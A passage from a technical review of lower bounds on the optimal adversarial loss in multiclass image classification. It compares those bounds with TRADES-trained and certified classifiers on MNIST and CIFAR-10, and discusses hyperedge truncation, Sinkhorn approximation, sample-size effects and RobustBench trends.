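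When the loss is low, few examples can have q = 1/2. Each one adds half its probability to the loss, so if L*(2) is 10%, they make up at most 20% of the data. On MNIST, Dai and colleagues found almost the same distribution of q with and without triples at small budgets. At larger budgets, many examples had values near 1/2, but very few of them belonged to triangles of conflicts that were also hyperedges. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar. Triples had a clearer effect in an artificial problem with three overlapping clouds of points, where most values were near 1/2 and adding the triples moved some of them to about 1/3 or 2/3.

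The same reasoning gives a rule for when to stop adding larger hyperedges. Suppose adding every triple leaves the bound exactly unchanged. Then the solution with triples is also optimal for the edges alone. By a standard rounding argument, it remains optimal for the edges after we round every q below 1/2 down to 0 and every q above 1/2 up to 1. No hyperedge can have three members at exactly 1/2, because they would violate their triple's constraint. The rounded solution therefore satisfies the constraints for hyperedges of every size, so L*(2) equals L*. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3, the edge-only value should thus be the optimal loss, up to solver precision.

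Hyperedges can also stop affecting the optimal loss as the attacker gets stronger. García Trillos and colleagues give an example with six points in three classes. Three points form a small triangle, and each has a partner farther out. At first the best attack merges the three inner points. If all six points are equally likely, the optimal loss is then 1/3, while the edges alone give 1/4. Once the budget is large enough, the attacker instead merges each inner point with its partner. The optimal loss rises to 1/2, and the edges alone give the same value.

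### An independent check and faster methods

García Trillos and colleagues tested truncation separately on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using ten classes of 100 images each and both Euclidean and ℓ∞ attackers. Keeping only pairs gave nearly the same results as keeping both pairs and triples, as long as the loss was below 0.3. They also compared truncation with the full calculation on four classes of 50 images. Pairs alone gave the exact loss in almost every case where the loss was no more than about 0.3.

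Differences appeared beyond that point, especially under ℓ∞, where every set of pairwise conflicting examples is a hyperedge, so truncation discards more. García Trillos and colleagues regard these high losses as less relevant because a loss of 20% already suggests that the training budget should be smaller. That is reasonable when choosing a training budget, but less reassuring when the goal is to know the optimal loss at a large budget.

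Their main contribution is a faster approximate method based on the Sinkhorn algorithm, a standard tool in optimal transport. It adds a term to the attacker's covering problem that rewards spreading the weight over many hyperedges. A parameter η sets the strength of this term. The weight of each hyperedge then has a simple form,

exp((sum of g_v over its members − 1) / η),

with one adjustable number g_v for each example. All these numbers start at 0. In each round the algorithm finds the class whose coverage differs most from its examples' probabilities, then adjusts that class's numbers to make its coverage exact. It repeats this until the total mismatch is small. A final step removes excess weight and fills any shortfall with hyperedges of a single example.

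Each round needs only sums over the hyperedges, not a linear program. For ten classes of 100 images with hyperedges of up to three examples, the worst-case number of operations grows like 100³, compared with 100⁹ for linear programming. The method still has to list the hyperedges, so it also slows down at large budgets.

The corrected weights form a valid cover, which limits the accuracy of every classifier, so the method gives a true lower bound on the loss. In the experiments, the bound was always below the linear-programming value but fairly close to it. A smaller η reduces the difference but takes longer, and values below about 0.01 can make the arithmetic unstable. The numbers g_v also yield an approximate robust classifier, but García Trillos and colleagues point out that it is defined only for inputs within the attacker's reach of the training examples.

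*Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification* (2024) avoids listing all the hyperedges. It adapts a method that solves the covering problem for a small pool of hyperedges, then searches for new ones that would improve the cover. It finds candidates by randomly changing hyperedges already in use. The approach is promising because there is always an optimal cover with no more hyperedges than examples, however many hyperedges exist. Stopping the search early still leaves a valid cover, which gives a valid lower bound on the loss.

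More recent papers have extended the theory. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, cover cross-entropy and several other losses, and note that truncation still gives valid lower bounds for them. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, study how the optimal loss varies across random samples of data. Neither paper's main contribution is a faster way to find the optimal 0-1 loss.

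### Choosing a bound

L*(2) is the best place to start. If it is 0, no examples conflict and the optimal loss is 0 too. Otherwise, the Caro–Wei bound takes little extra computation, and if it is close to L*(2), there is no reason to go further. If the two differ more, L*(3) is worth a few hours of computing, especially when many examples have a q near 1/2. If L*(3) equals L*(2), larger hyperedges can be ignored.

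When L*(2) is close to 1/2, larger hyperedges are essential, and the Sinkhorn method or column generation may be the only practical way to include them. The pairwise combination is a fallback for budgets at which even the edge-only program is too large. If the pairwise value is high, no classifier can do well at that budget, but a low value is weak evidence that a good classifier exists.

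## Comparing trained classifiers with the optimal loss

Dai and colleagues trained networks on the same images they used to calculate the optimal loss, then measured how far the networks' loss exceeded it. In every comparison, the attacker could move an image only a limited Euclidean distance. The exact comparisons used three classes from each dataset, with 1,000 training images per class: the digits 1, 4 and 7 from MNIST, and planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10. For the ten-class problems, the team used the full training sets and compared the networks' loss with bounds on the optimum.

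The team trained its classifiers with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that minimises the cross-entropy on unaltered images plus a penalty for predictions that change when a simulated attacker alters the image. The penalty's weight, β, was 1 for MNIST and 6 for CIFAR-10. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and WideResNet-28-10, a much larger network common in robustness research, for CIFAR-10. Standard adversarial training generally did worse than TRADES on MNIST and could not fit the CIFAR-10 images at the budgets tested.

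The team measured the loss by attacking the training images with APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. APGD is one part of AutoAttack, and a single attack can miss alterations that another finds. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues show this on a small scale in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, where one attack leaves 27 of 50 images correctly classified and a second attack then fools the network on one of those 27. The measured losses may therefore be too low and the true gaps larger, as in the two-class studies.

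### How far training fell short

On three-class CIFAR-10, TRADES did not get the loss much below 0.6 at a budget where the optimal loss is near 0. Guessing among three equally common labels gives a loss of 0.667, so the network did only slightly better than guessing under attack. At larger budgets, training generally failed to converge and the loss was the same as for guessing.

One possible reason is the TRADES objective. A network that gives every image the same probabilities has no robustness penalty, because no attacker can change its predictions. When the attacker is strong and β is large, training may find this solution most easily, even though its cross-entropy is high.

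The ten-class networks also had a far higher loss than the optimum on both datasets, even at small attack budgets. Their loss exceeded the Caro–Wei upper bound on the optimal loss, so loose bounds cannot explain the gap.

Dai and colleagues note that the three-class gap is much larger than the gap in the two-class studies, and suggest that robust training fits the data less well as classes are added. Part of the increase arises because the loss when training fails completely is higher with more classes. If the optimum is 0, the gap in that case is 1/2 with two classes, 2/3 with three and 9/10 with ten. Better evidence for their suggestion comes from CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1, where the two-class network fitted its training images perfectly but the three-class network did not. This comparison is still imperfect, because the two experiments used different classes, networks and training methods.

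A classifier built by hand does reach the optimum on a simple artificial problem at smaller budgets. Dai and colleagues drew 1,000 points from each of three round Gaussian clouds in the plane, centred at a distance of 3 from the origin, and built a classifier that divides the plane into three regions, one per cloud. It matched the optimal loss up to a budget of 2.5 for tight clouds (variance 0.05) and 2.3 for wider ones (variance 0.5). At larger budgets the optimal classifier does better by randomising, as in the triangle example.

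### Larger networks and hard examples

The gap could arise because the network cannot represent a good enough classifier, or because training fails to find one. To test the first explanation, Dai and colleagues trained three WideResNets of different sizes on the three-class CIFAR-10 problem. The larger networks had a lower loss at the smallest budget tested, 1, but this advantage generally disappeared at larger budgets. In the two-class work, Bhagoji and colleagues also found that the choice of architecture helped training converge, while the activation function (the nonlinear step between layers) made almost no difference.

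The team also tried removing hard examples, which have a q below 1 in the optimal solution. Even the optimal classifier cannot always get these right under attack, so they might have been disrupting training. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3, removing them raised the loss from 0.57 to 0.64. Both figures cover the whole training set, including the removed examples, which puts the network that never saw them at a disadvantage. That disadvantage is small if the optimal loss at this budget is near 0, since few examples can then have a q below 1. The paper gives only one figure for each setting, so some of the difference may be chance, but there is no sign that hard examples kept training from converging.

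### Fitting the training images and recognising new ones

When the optimal loss is exactly 0, a simple nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training image, has zero robust loss on the training set. Suppose that any two training examples with different labels are more than 2ε apart, and the attacker moves an example x by at most ε. The altered input is within ε of x but more than ε from every example with a different label, because otherwise x would be within 2ε of one of them. The nearest training example therefore has the correct label.

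An optimal loss of 0 means that no examples conflict, so checking the distance between the closest two examples with different labels is enough to identify these cases without solving the linear program.

CIFAR-10 images are far apart compared with common attack budgets. The average distance to the nearest image of another class is 8.2 for deer and 10.9 for trucks. On MNIST, this average ranges from 4.3 for 1s to 7.1 for 0s. These averages describe typical images, but the optimal loss rises above 0 as soon as the closest pair from different classes conflicts.

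The nearest-neighbour rule would also fit in a network of ordinary size. The stored image x_i nearest to an input x is the one with the largest value of x·x_i − ‖x_i‖²/2. One layer can calculate this for all 3,000 images in the three-class problem. Each image has 3,072 numbers, so the layer needs about 9.2 million weights. WideResNet-28-10 has about 36 million parameters, which is more than enough, though its convolutional design may make this function hard to represent.

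The gap at these budgets is therefore a failure to fit the training images. A network with zero robust loss on those images might still not be robust on new ones. Comparing raw pixels is a poor way to recognise what a photograph shows, since a ship and a plane against similar blue backgrounds may be closer together than two pictures of ships. The two-class CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 1 fitted its training images but still failed on new ones.

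### The effect of sample size

As in the two-class work, the optimal loss tends to be lower on a finite sample than on the underlying distribution. A fixed classifier's average loss over many random samples equals its loss on the distribution. The optimal loss comes from the best classifier for each sample, so its average can only be lower or equal. Similarly, the average optimal loss never falls as the sample grows, because a fixed classifier's loss on a large sample is the average of its losses on the smaller subsamples.

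Dai and colleagues' results for the digits 1, 4 and 7 show how large the effect can be:

| Budget | Test set | 1,000 training images per class | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.0025 | 0.0020 | 0.0045 |
| 2.5 | 0.0149 | 0.0193 | 0.0260 |
| 3.0 | 0.0773 | 0.0877 | 0.1098 |
| 3.5 | 0.2181 | 0.2283 | 0.2587 |
| 4.0 | 0.3987 | 0.4083 | not reported |

The full training set has about six times as many images as the smaller sample. Its optimal loss is 25% higher at a budget of 3 and more than twice as high at a budget of 2. Two sample sizes are too few to tell how much further the optimal loss would rise with more data.

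Dai and colleagues explain that they used training data because they wanted to measure how well training methods fit it. Sample size is not a problem for this purpose, because the network and the optimal classifier are evaluated on the same examples. The optimum for the underlying distribution would matter if the goal were to predict errors on new images.

They also point out that the test set and a training sample of the same size have similar optima, 0.0773 and 0.0877 for a budget of 3. This suggests that the training images are not unusually easy or hard to separate. The objection about sample size remains, because both samples have about 1,000 images per class and the optimum computed on each should be too low by a similar amount.

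The test-set figure is also of little use for judging generalisation, since the classifier that attains it depends on the test images and their labels. It would be more informative to build the optimal classifier from the training images and measure its robust loss on the test images, but the paper does not report such an experiment.

Dohmatob's *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) instead derives lower bounds for the underlying distribution in the two-class case. These bounds apply directly to errors on new inputs. However, the explicit bounds require assumptions about the distribution's shape, such as how quickly its tails thin out, that are difficult to verify for photographs.

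### Certified classifiers

An attack can prove that a classifier fails on an image, but it cannot prove that the classifier is safe. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no permitted alteration of the image changes the classifier's answer. The certified loss is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong or that have no certificate. Some images without a certificate may still be safe, so the certified loss is at least as high as the true robust loss.

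Dai and colleagues took the best certified results of the time from the leaderboard that accompanies Li, Xie and Li's *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness. At a budget of 2.0, the lowest certified loss was 0.44 on MNIST and 0.8 on CIFAR-10. Against weaker attackers, it was 0.27 on MNIST (budget 1.52) and 0.6 on CIFAR-10 (budget 1.0).

Dai and colleagues report an optimal loss of 0 in all four cases. For MNIST at a budget of 2.0, the 0 must have been rounded down, because they report an optimal loss of 0.0045 for the digits 1, 4 and 7 on the full training set, and adding the other seven digits cannot remove those errors. The difference is tiny compared with a certified loss of 0.44.

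A more important problem is that the comparison almost certainly mixes two sets of images. The optimum of 0 is for training images, but researchers normally report certified accuracy on test images, and *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) defines it that way. The certified losses therefore include ordinary mistakes on new images, errors an attacker can cause, and images that the certificate fails to cover. The optimum on the test images would probably also be close to 0 at these budgets, but only a classifier that had seen the test labels could be sure of reaching it. The certified results show how far practice was from perfect robustness on new images, but they are not evidence that training failed to fit the data.

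### CIFAR-10 since 2023

RobustBench tests CIFAR-10 classifiers against a Euclidean attacker with a budget of 0.5, using AutoAttack on test images. The top entry, from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), has a robust loss of 15.0%. Without an attacker, it misclassifies 4.5% of the images. The researchers trained it on extra images generated by a diffusion model. An earlier method coauthored by Sihui Dai and Prateek Mittal also used generated images and reached a robust loss of 22.8% with a smaller network.

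The lowest loss on this leaderboard fell from 30.8% in 2019 to 17.7% in 2021 and 15.0% in 2023, but has not fallen since. The newest entry, from June 2024, has a loss of 15.7%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found only 20 robust models in this category in July 2026, none published after 2024. The corresponding ℓ∞ category had 98, and its record continued to improve in 2024. Progress against Euclidean attackers may therefore have stalled more from a lack of attention than because of a technical limit.

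On the training images, the optimal loss at a budget of 0.5 is 0, since it is 0 even at the larger budget of 2.0. RobustBench generally excludes classifiers that randomise, but this does not raise the lowest achievable loss here because a hard classifier can reach the optimum.

Bunzel also found that the 20 robust models were on average 3.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered test images than ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. Conflicts between training images cannot explain this drop, because at a budget of 0.5 some classifier gets every training image right both with and without an attacker. The drop must come from the way networks learn or generalise.

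Research on certified robustness has continued, but mostly at smaller budgets than those in the 2023 comparison. One approach limits how quickly a network's output can change. If a two-class score changes by at most K times the distance the input moves, its sign cannot change within a distance of |score|/K. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach to networks with more than a billion parameters and improved on earlier CIFAR-10 results at budgets from about 0.14 to 0.42. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* gives 78.1% as the best certified accuracy at the smallest of these budgets before their work.

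Another approach, randomised smoothing, can certify larger budgets. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote over the network's answers. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p, the certified radius is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 1 requires the network to give the same label on 97.7% of the noisy copies, and certifying a radius of 2 requires 99.997%. More noise reduces the required agreement but makes the image harder to recognise.

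*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses one smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image and another to classify it. At a radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 15.7% higher in relative terms than that of earlier methods that adapt the noise to the input. The same relative gain over the 2023 leader's 40% accuracy would lower the loss from 0.60 to about 0.54, but this is only an illustration because Sun and colleagues compared against different methods.

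The main CIFAR-10 results differ in both budget and data:

| Result | Budget | Images | Measured with | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-class TRADES network, Dai and colleagues | 3.0 | training | APGD | 0.57 |
| Best certified classifier in 2023 | 2.0 | test | certificate | 0.80 |
| Best certified classifier in 2023 | 1.0 | test | certificate | 0.60 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.5 | test | AutoAttack | 0.15 |
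| Best certified classifier before LipNeXt | 0.14 | test | certificate | 0.22 |

The loss of 0.15 is not evidence of progress over the 2023 certified losses of 0.60 and 0.80, because the attacker is weaker and an attack gives a lower figure than a certificate for the same classifier. At a fixed budget of 0.5, robustness on test images improved until 2023 and then stalled. Certified accuracy at a budget of 1.0 has probably improved somewhat. None of the newer results includes loss on the training images at budgets of 1 to 3, where Dai and colleagues found that training failed, so they cannot show whether current methods fit those images any better.
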